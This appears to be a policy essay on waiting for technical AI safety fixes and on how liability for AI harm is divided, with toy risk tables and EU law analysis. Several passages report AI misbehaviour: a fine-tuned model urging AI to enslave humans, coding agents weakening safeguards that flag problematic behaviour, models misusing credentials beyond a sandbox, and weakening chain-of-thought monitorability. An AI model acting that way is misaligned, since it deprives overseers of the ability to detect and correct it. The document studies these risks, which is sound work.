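Vaccines meet all three rules for a technical fix. They work even in a badly run health system, their benefits are hard to dispute, and researchers have been improving them for more than two centuries. Teaching children to read meets none of the rules. Researchers have studied it for as long as they have studied most diseases, but no method has won lasting acceptance. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the rules in their original form as a broad heuristic, so a fix that breaks one won't necessarily fail.

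Developers don't understand cause and effect well in *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. They train a model on examples and feedback, but they can't be sure how this will change its behaviour in other situations. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious advice in reply to unrelated questions and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

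Alignment is also hard to assess. A health service can count cases of measles, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently outside it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR, reports that even measuring what models can do is becoming more difficult. Vallor and Luger add that if the aim is to align AI with "our values and intentions", somebody has to decide whose values and intentions those are, which can't be done with a technical test.

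Alignment does somewhat better on the rule about a technical core. Most developers train their models on human feedback, so researchers have something to improve. But the methods for managing risk are far from standard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is still working with companies on best practice that might one day inform formal standards. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems.

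Alignment as a whole therefore looks more like teaching reading than like vaccination. Smaller problems look much better suited to a technical fix. If a model sometimes deletes files by mistake, its developer can require a person's approval for every deletion. The link between cause and effect is clear, anyone can count the lost files, and access controls are an old technology. But a fix this simple is usually available already, so there is little reason to wait for it.

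Sarewitz and Nelson don't call for abandoning research on problems that break the rules, but they think its funders should describe it honestly, as a long-term effort with "a significant chance of failure". A company that releases a model assuming somebody will solve alignment before anything serious happens is expecting much more from research than that description justifies.

### Arguments for waiting

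People who start work on a risk early may waste their effort, because tools improve. A team that spent 2015 designing safeguards for the game-playing programs of the time might have found few of them useful for today's language models. Early rules also rest on guesses about what will go wrong. If AI systems become good at research, they may solve in a month safety problems that would take people years.

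A technical fix could also avoid the problems that competition causes. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* sets out a similar argument about climate change. Countries fight over who must cut emissions, but if clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, they will all want it and will have no burden to share. Likewise, a safety technique that also made models more useful would spread without treaties or fines, because no company would fall behind its competitors by adopting it.

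These are good reasons not to settle on a permanent solution too soon, but much weaker reasons to take no precautions in the meantime. Doctors who have no cure for an infection can still isolate the patient, and doing so is worthwhile even if a cure arrives a year later.

### Arguments against waiting

Harm may come before the fix does, and the technology may become harder to change in the meantime. Singhal cites a dilemma described by the British writer David Collingridge, in which a technology is easy to change when it is new, before people know what it will do, but much harder to change once they have found out. By the time a company is sure that its AI agents are dangerous, thousands of businesses may depend on them.

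The promise of a later fix can also weaken precautions now. A manager who expects next year's model to stop misbehaving has less reason to pay for close monitoring of this year's. She may sincerely believe the fix is coming, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

A later fix can't undo some harms. Air Canada could correct its chatbot and pay Jake Moffatt what he had lost, but an update can't retrieve a model's weights once somebody has copied them, or bring back a person who was killed with an earlier model's help. The people exposed to these risks before a fix arrives usually haven't chosen them and may get little of the profit.

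### A toy model of the wait

A simple model with invented numbers can show how the speed of a fix and the size of the risk work together. Suppose that each month a serious harm occurs with probability *p*. Independently, a fix that removes the risk for good arrives with probability *q*. The chance that neither happens in a given month is *(1 − p)(1 − q)*, so the chance that at least one of them happens is *p + q − pq*. Months in which nothing happens don't change the odds for later months. The chance that harm comes first is therefore

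*p / (p + q − pq)*

This counts a month with both a harm and a fix as one in which harm came first.

| Monthly chance of harm (*p*) | Monthly chance of a fix (*q*) | Chance that harm comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 2% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 9% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% |
| 3% | 15% | 17% |

Even a 1% monthly risk adds up during the wait for a technical fix. A fix with a 5% chance of arriving each month takes 20 months on average, and one with a 2% chance takes 50.

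Precautions matter about as much as research. Halving the monthly risk to 0.5% lowers the chance of harm from 17% to 9%, and doubling the speed of research has almost the same effect. The company can usually take precautions straight away, whereas nobody can make a discovery happen on demand. But if people relax because they expect a quick fix, and the monthly risk doubles to 2%, the chance of harm rises to 29%, which is not much better than the 34% they would have faced with a slow fix and proper care.

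The model leaves out how bad the harm would be and how much good the system does in the meantime. It also assumes that the fix works completely, which Weinberg would have doubted. Small accidents often serve as warnings and speed up repairs, so waiting may be safer than the table suggests. But the monthly risk may grow as AI models become more capable. Nobody knows the true values of *p* and *q* for alignment, so the model is useful for comparing policies but not for judging whether a company's own wait is safe.

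### Having AI do the research

The most ambitious plan for a later fix is to have AI find it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a programme to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

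OpenAI still has a version of this aim. It says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and points out that such a system could also do research on safety and alignment. It admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to self-improving AI, and that "we cannot assume" progress in safety will keep pace.

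OpenAI's agents have improved quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

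OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed the kinds of work they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate the change in the agents' ability. The figures also cover AI research in general, and alignment research may be harder to automate. In its September analysis, OpenAI measured success only on tasks whose outcomes it could establish. Nobody can check whether a model will still behave well in a year as reliably as an engineer can check whether a program runs.

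Another problem with the plan is that people who can't yet tell whether an AI system is aligned have reason to doubt its work on alignment, especially when that work is too difficult for them to check. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent might do this without any sinister plan, simply because the safeguards slow down its task.

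Supporters of the plan can answer that checking work is often easier than producing it. Human researchers can test each result on small models, or use an older, more trusted system to look for mistakes in a newer one's work. This approach is sensible and could work well for the parts of alignment research that have measurable results. It helps less when a mistake shows up only after a model is capable enough to do serious damage.

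Experts also disagree about how far automation will go. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop at Georgetown University, describes some observers who expect full automation, with a rapid rise in AI abilities and less human understanding and control. Others regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of earlier practice. If they are right, AI will probably not deliver a fix soon. If the first group is right, AI could speed up the danger as well as the fix. In the last row of the table, where automated research triples both monthly chances, harm still comes first 17% of the time, and it comes sooner. The plan lowers the risk only if AI speeds up safety research more than everything else.

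### Repairs that work and checks that weaken

Some technical fixes clearly work. If none did, waiting for one would be unreasonable. Anthropic has tested how often its models misuse files and credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. Its newest models did this much less often than an earlier one. This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce a particular kind of misbehaviour once they know about it.

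People can fix a risk later only if they know about it. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it produces while it works. AISI has tracked how well this monitoring is likely to work on the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

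These findings are compatible, but together they make test results harder to interpret. When a measured rate of misbehaviour falls, the model may be behaving better, or the testers may be catching less. An action such as opening a forbidden file leaves a record whatever the chain of thought contains, so the improvement Anthropic found is probably at least partly real. But a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in tests and badly in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that oversight matters all the more because "alignment is not solved".

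A developer who plans to repair a model later needs good monitoring now, to limit the harm and to learn what needs repairing. If monitoring gets worse with each new model, delaying the fix also makes it harder to find.

### Leaving the judgement to the model

Developers sometimes treat training the model as the fix. They can't write a rule for every situation, so they try to train the model to make good decisions on its own. Singhal argues that this invites the *conscience fallacy*, his term for the belief that a system is safe because somebody has installed a conscience in its most visible part.

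In Singhal's account, people supply a model's judgement. They write the texts it learns from, rank its answers, draft the principles it should follow and set the thresholds that determine which safeguards surround it. He compares a trained model to a speed bump, an example he takes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A speed bump still slows drivers long after the engineer has left, and a trained model likewise applies the judgements of people who are no longer there. Training can change those judgements in ways that none of them expected. But when developers say that a model "went rogue", Singhal thinks they are describing a gap in human judgement as an act of the machine.

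He sees two dangers in this. The first is false assurance. A model can refuse a request that looks harmful, but it has only the information it is given. A firefighter and a burglar might ask for the same plan of a building's exits, and the model cannot independently check which of them is asking. The second danger is that people look for responsibility in the wrong place. The developer answers each failure with a new safeguard or revised principles, and nobody asks who decided to connect the model to the building's records.

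Singhal accepts that safeguards inside the model are necessary, and that company frameworks also consider how people use the model. He objects that the developer chooses which risks to count and then judges its own precautions sufficient. He says his argument is about what deserves to be called safety and leaves open how well the safeguards work. So it is a good argument against relying on trained judgement alone, but it is not evidence that such judgement is useless.

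OpenAI has moved further towards trained judgement. In October 2026 it rewrote its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and must stay faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits that remain.

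There is a strong case for training AI agents to consider what people want. Suppose a woman asks an agent to free up space on her computer without mentioning photographs, and the largest folder contains the only copies of her wedding photographs. An agent that follows her words literally might delete the folder, but one trained to consider what she wants would probably ask her first. No list of rules could cover every such case, and a person can't supervise every step of an agent that does hours of work in minutes.

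Chatham House, a policy institute in London, doubts that machines can have ethical judgement. It thinks they can only imitate it, and that the imitation could fail when they meet something unexpected. The owner of the photographs may not care whether the agent has real ethics, as long as it leaves the folder alone. But the warning about unexpected cases is harder to dismiss, because those are the cases that trained judgement is supposed to handle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case.

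OpenAI says its current models do not fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Until those methods work, a business that uses the models is relying partly on a later fix, knowingly or not. Even if a model had excellent judgement, the company that trained it and the business that gave it access to people's files would still have to check its work.

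### When waiting is defensible

A company can reasonably leave a risk for a later technical fix mainly when the harm done in the meantime can be reversed. If a translation program handles legal terms badly, its developer can warn lawyers, release the program and improve it over the following year, because people can correct most of its mistakes. A company can't reasonably do the same with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, however promising the research on a fix, because no fix could undo an attack.

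Waiting for a fix also makes sense only if somebody is working on it, with enough money, staff and computing power to have a fair chance of finding it. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's tally of research effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI calls the tally a proxy rather than a full count of hours, but it is better evidence of intent than an announcement. A company can also commit time instead of money, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

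The company should set a deadline and decide in advance what it will stop doing if the fix hasn't arrived by then. In the toy model, suppose it withdraws the system after 12 months without a fix. With a monthly risk of 1%, the chance of harm is about 9% if the monthly chance of a fix is 5%, about 10% if it is 2%, and 11% if no fix ever comes. Without the deadline, the first two figures would be 17% and 34%, and the third would approach 100% over time. People who hope for a fix tend to be optimistic about when it will come, and a deadline greatly reduces the risk this optimism creates.

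A stopping point works best when it includes the changes required before work resumes. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the institute's three conditions for resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a fresh look at how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its testing after making those changes. OpenAI's commitment is vaguer. The company promises to respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping, whenever going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", which leaves it to decide at the time what is unacceptable.

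OpenAI did act on this commitment after the Hugging Face attack, when it paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But restricting one model can easily shift work to others. In August, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure conditions. In the following week, the computing power they used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. This may be harmless if the other models are safer, but if the danger lies in the research as a whole, a stopping point has to cover all of it.

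Finally, someone must be accountable if the fix fails. Singhal proposes that incident reports should record who made the decisions as well as what the model did. A company could also record, before anything goes wrong, who decided to proceed without a fix, what they knew and when they expected the fix to arrive. The record should name an office as well as a person, because people may leave before the fix is due. Both leaders of Superalignment left within a year of its start, although its deadline was four years. Whether the law would also make the company pay for a fix it never supplied is a separate question.

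## How responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users

When a company promises a fix that never arrives, others could usually have prevented the harm too. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose AI model, and a software firm with six employees builds it into a program that reads handwritten prescriptions and prints labels. A pharmacy buys the program. The program misreads 0.5 mg as 5 mg, and a patient takes ten times her dose and ends up in intensive care.

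The developer knew from its tests that the model sometimes missed decimal points, and meant to correct this in the next version. The deployer, a software firm, had set no upper limit on doses. The user, a pharmacist, had not compared the label with the prescription.

### Where the criteria disagree

Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several criteria for dividing responsibility in such cases, and they point to different parties:

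- *Knowledge.* The developer knew about the decimal points but not that anyone was using the model for prescriptions. The pharmacist knew that 5 mg was an unusual dose but not that the program made this kind of mistake.
- *Control.* The developer controlled the model, and the pharmacist controlled whether the patient got the tablets.
- *Power to prevent.* The software firm could have added a dose limit in an afternoon.
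- *Benefit.* All three made or saved money. The developer earned very little from this pharmacy but a great deal from all its customers together.
- *Ability to pay.* Only the developer could easily afford the damages, whoever was at fault.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in AI supply chains generally. Developers know the limits of their models but not how people will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less skilled, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs. Users know the least about the model, though they best understand what they are using it for. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that a party can coherently be held accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. No party in the pharmacy case had enough of both to meet that condition.

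The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that culpability should carry less weight, because if it were the main criterion, developers and operators would excuse themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Kolt would ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A court could consider whether a company had seen the safety tests, whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and how much money and technical skill it had.

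Kolt's test gives a clear answer when one large company can both prevent the harm and pay for it. But in the pharmacy case, the firm that could most easily have prevented the harm is the one least able to pay. Ability to pay is also a poor reason to hold someone responsible, since a rich passer-by doesn't owe damages for a crash she only watched. It is a better reason for choosing among parties that all helped cause the harm.

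Another drawback of using control and knowledge as criteria is that companies can choose to have less of them. Kolt quotes a warning that if liability depends on control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their AI programs. Reed and colleagues make the same point about knowledge. A company can plausibly say it didn't know if it hardly monitors its AI, whereas close monitoring would produce evidence against it.

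Courts can reduce both problems by asking what a company could have known and controlled with reasonable effort. American agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, similarly makes the person in charge liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

Agency law also expects more from agents with special skills, but Kolt is more cautious about applying this principle to AI. If the law held a specialised medical agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one, companies like OpenAI and Google might stop building specialised agents and leave that work to firms with fewer resources, such as one with six employees. The resulting agents might be less safe.

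### The Hand formula and the cheapest avoider

Another way to divide responsibility starts from the cost of prevention. Learned Hand, the judge in the case about radios on tugboats, put this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk in New York harbour, and the man in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. Hand wrote that a party is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

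*B < P × L*

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the cost has to be compared with the *reduction* in expected loss. Suppose that without precautions, the pharmacy has a 5% chance each year of seriously injuring a patient through a misread dose, and that the injury would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. Each party has one precaution that would lower the chance to 1% and so save an expected $40,000:

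| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Worth taking alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrain the model | $60,000 | No |
| Deployer | Add a dose limit | $8,000 | Yes |
| User | Compare every label with the prescription | $20,000 | Yes |

Under Hand's formula, both the software firm and the pharmacy were careless. But if the software firm had added the limit, the remaining expected loss would have been only $10,000, and the pharmacy's $20,000 check would not have been worth its cost. So whether one party is careless can depend on what it has reason to think the others are doing.

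In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a simpler rule that places the loss on the *cheapest avoider*, the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Here that is the software firm. The rule gives one party a clear reason to act and spares the others from paying for duplicate precautions.

However, the answer changes with the number of customers. Suppose 100 firms have built the same model into similar programs, each for one pharmacy. Adding dose limits to all 100 programs would cost $800,000, while the developer could still retrain the model once for $60,000. The developer is now the cheapest avoider, but a court would miss this if it looked only at the injured patient and her pharmacy.

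The developer could also have emailed its customers to warn them that the model missed decimal points, which would have been much cheaper than retraining it. If the warning would have led the software firm to add a dose limit, staying silent was careless by Hand's formula, even with a single pharmacy.

These calculations need numbers that people rarely have for AI, especially for new kinds of failure. They also add up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. The patient never agreed to risk her health to save a software firm $8,000, and she might reasonably think she was owed the dose limit even if it had cost somewhat more than it saved.

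### When one party cannot pay

The cheapest-avoider rule can put the whole loss on one party. Under *comparative fault*, a court divides the damages in proportion to each party's fault, as a jury did between Tesla and a driver who was using its Autopilot. There is no formula for setting the percentages. Suppose a patient's damages are $1 million, and a jury gives 30% of the fault to the developer for not passing on what it knew, 50% to the software firm, which is bankrupt, and 20% to the pharmacy.

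If each party is liable only for its own share, the patient loses the software firm's half. Under *joint and several liability*, she can demand the full amount from any of the parties, which must then settle the division among themselves. The last column assumes that the developer and the pharmacy split the missing half in proportion to their own fault:

| | Share of fault | Each liable for its own share | Joint and several liability |
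|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | 30% | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Deployer pays | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| User pays | 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Patient receives | | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

Some places combine the two rules. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's damages were economic, she would receive all of that and half of the remaining $400,000, for a total of $800,000.

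Under joint liability, the developer pays twice its share because another company went bankrupt. That seems harsh, but somebody has to bear the loss, and the patient is the only one who had no dealings with the software firm and did nothing wrong. The developer could also have required its business customers to carry insurance. Making the pharmacy pay is harder to defend, since a small shop with 20% of the fault may have to close if it owes $400,000.

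### What supply chains hide

The example is unrealistic because everyone can see who did what. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain why outsiders, and even the companies involved, often can't. Many AI products combine services that different companies run and control. Each company usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with in turn. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company cannot see.

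The pharmacy may know only the software firm, and the developer may never have heard of the pharmacy. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was made and how people will use it, so often nobody can do one. If a facial recognition service works badly on some groups of people, every application built on it has the same problem, and a customer who notices may not be able to tell where it started.

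The chain can also change from one use to the next. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, a service that detects a face in a video triggers a separate service to identify the person, which may trigger a third to record the person's presence and send an alert. If the first service detects no face, the others don't run. Developers also update their models, so a customer's careful assessment may no longer be accurate a few months later.

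Some of this obscurity benefits the companies at the top of the chain. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard contracts in which providers disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through their services while reserving the right to change or withdraw them at will. Nissenbaum complained of "ownership without liability" in the 1990s, when sellers shipped software on disks. Providers now run the software on their own servers, so they have more control than those sellers did but still disclaim responsibility. Small customers usually have to accept the contract or do without the service.

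Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking how data moves between companies and requiring AI providers to identify their customers, as banks must. They admit that such checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain. They analyse how these markets work but don't measure how often investigators fail to trace a harm. The accountability horizon mainly limits what companies can know in advance. After an accident, a court can order each company in turn to disclose its records, although few patients could afford to pursue a case through five companies. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, such difficulties have already led people to argue for strict liability.

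### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud and loss of privacy to weapons and dangerous capabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated seven groups of actors from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), but only for risks they knew about.

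Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) also received 4 to 5 for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks.

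The researchers counted ratings as a consensus only if at least 90% fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The experts met this strict standard for most ratings of developers but agreed less about who was moderately responsible.

The ratings are good evidence of what specialists expect from developers and governments, but weaker evidence of what either owes. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. An expert might therefore have given developers a 5 because they ought to act, because only they can, or because they cause the problem. More data would not settle who owes what, since the study describes the disagreement about responsibility as largely a disagreement about values.

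The sample also leans towards people who worry about AI. Some experts nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. A bank that uses AI has an interest in placing responsibility on developers, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

The ratings also do not translate into shares of damages. Developers and governments can both score 5 for the same risk, and the questions covered whole categories of risk over five years. The study is therefore little help in deciding who should pay for a particular patient's overdose.

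### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties by role, though its labels differ from ordinary usage. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and an employer that uses the program is the deployer.

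The Act classes ranking job applicants as a high-risk use. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, maintain the quality of the data it enters, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must stop using it. Reed and colleagues point out that most of the duties of users, such as this employer, require care rather than results. The employer must monitor the system, but it doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will suffer harm.

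Under Article 25, as adopted in 2024, a deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

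An employer that starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could fall under the third rule. It would then have all of a provider's obligations, including proper testing and documentation, for a system it did not build. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft of this rule in 2023. They argued that the new provider could never meet duties about how the model was made, that the company that made it would have no obligations, and that some customers would pretend to comply. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could do that with a line in its terms of service, much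 like the disclaimers that Cobbe and colleagues describe.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the AI Office can already enforce. They must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. Reed and colleagues note that this information will be generic, because a developer can't predict how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

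The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also added fines for companies that break their duties to cooperate under Article 25. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, stresses that the delay did not suspend the Act's prohibitions or the duties on general-purpose models.

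### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act sets rules for companies but doesn't compensate anyone they injure. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help injured people claim compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on carelessness.

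The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left people arguing about whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless.

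In the pharmacy case, the software firm would be the manufacturer and the developer would be the maker of a component. If the decimal-point fault made both the program and the model defective, the two companies would be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could recover the full amount from the developer. Neither company could limit its liability to her by contract. The pharmacy did not make the product, so a claim that the pharmacist was careless would fall under national law.

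The directive can also make a manufacturer liable for failing to supply a safety update. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive doesn't itself require companies to provide updates, and a manufacturer is not liable if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it.

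The developer could also argue that the defect came from the design of the software firm's program or from the instructions that firm gave the developer. A manufacturer can argue that a legal requirement caused the defect, a much narrower defence than having obeyed the law, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This last defence could matter a great deal for AI that fails in unexpected ways, although countries may restrict it and it does not help a developer whose own tests revealed the fault.

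The rules on evidence should help people see past the accountability horizon. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely but would find excessively difficult to prove because the technology is so complex.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, and damage to people's private property or data. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system can't claim under it, because discrimination and purely financial losses aren't covered. The AI Liability Directive could have helped that applicant.

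### Uses a developer cannot control

Developers can object that these rules are too demanding. A general-purpose model has millions of users, and its developer can't foresee everything they will do with it. People don't usually expect a knife manufacturer to answer for a stabbing. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might refuse to serve small firms, monitor their customers much more closely or stop publishing models that anyone can download and study.

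The objection holds for uses that the developer could neither expect nor prevent. If the software firm had deliberately switched off a working dose limit to make the program faster, it would be unfair to blame the developer for the overdose. But a duty to take reasonable care requires the developer to guard against the misuse it can foresee and to say what it knows about the model's faults, not to control every use.

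A developer that runs its model on its own servers has much more control over how its product is used than a knife manufacturer does. It can often detect misuse, change the model overnight and cut off a customer. It gives up most of this control if it releases the model for anyone to download, but it decides whether to do so.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers in its ban on certain AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk duties added the ban, which applies from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system intended to make such images. It also breaks the rule if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose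 of making the images. According to the European Union's explanation, which measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, so a company that runs a website may have to do more monitoring than one that has published its model.

This approach works less well for faults that appear only in a particular setting. A model might read printed prescriptions perfectly but misread one doctor's handwriting. The pharmacy would notice long before the developer, who could hardly have tested for it.

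### Adding duties without subtracting any

Damages have to add up to the loss, so one party pays less when another pays more, but duties to prevent harm don't have to trade off this way. The developer's duty to report the fault doesn't reduce the pharmacist's duty to look at the label. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to reach developers and other suppliers, but say the aim is not to reduce the user's responsibility. Microsoft, which supplies AI to many such users, funded their research, though the paper's proposals would put new duties on companies like it.

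According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority in the Dutch child benefit scandal argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the discrimination came from a poorly understood model. The data protection authority rejected this argument, holding that an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its results. A developer's failure to explain the model better could be a reason to investigate the developer as well, but it would not excuse an authority that had used a system it didn't understand against thousands of families.

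Several layers of protection can be much safer than one. If the developer, the software firm and the pharmacist each miss a dangerous error one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only once in a thousand. Most of the benefit disappears if each relies on the others, like the engineers who assumed that somebody else in the chain would check. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many share responsibility, it can end up with nobody. They conclude that developers and governments should keep primary responsibility, and that everyone else should add protection without replacing them.

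Extra checks cost money, which is a good reason not to make every party do the same job. In the earlier calculation, the pharmacy's $20,000 check was not worth paying for once the program had a dose limit. But cost is a weaker objection to giving each party a duty that fits what it knows and controls. The developer can report known faults, the software firm can set limits and test the program on real prescriptions, and the pharmacist can query a dose that looks wrong and report the error. None of these duties costs very much, and no party can easily do another's.

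But a user can't carry out such duties without information from further up the supply chain. British financial regulation addresses this through contracts. According to Reed and colleagues, a bank that outsources its computing must make sure that the supplier discloses anything that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator and gives auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A pharmacy is too small a customer to obtain such terms, so it would gain more from a law that required the developer to report known faults to everyone who builds on its model, and those firms to pass the warnings on.

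## How delegation changes behaviour and who gets blamed

A patient who receives the wrong dose can easily find the pharmacist who gave it to her, but she may never hear of the company that trained the model. If people mostly blame whoever is closest to the harm, everyone else has a reason to delegate decisions that might cause it. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people delegate for this reason.

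### Letting someone else be unfair

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could split the points equally or unfairly, with nine each for A and player B and one each for the two C players. In some sessions, A could also leave the choice to B, who could not refuse. In some sessions, one of the C players could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the others.

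When A chose the unfair split directly, the Cs took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A left the choice to B and B chose the same split, they took an average of 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. An A who delegated could therefore expect to end up with 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for sharing equally and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly. The share of As who delegated was 17% when the Cs could not punish and 56% when they could.

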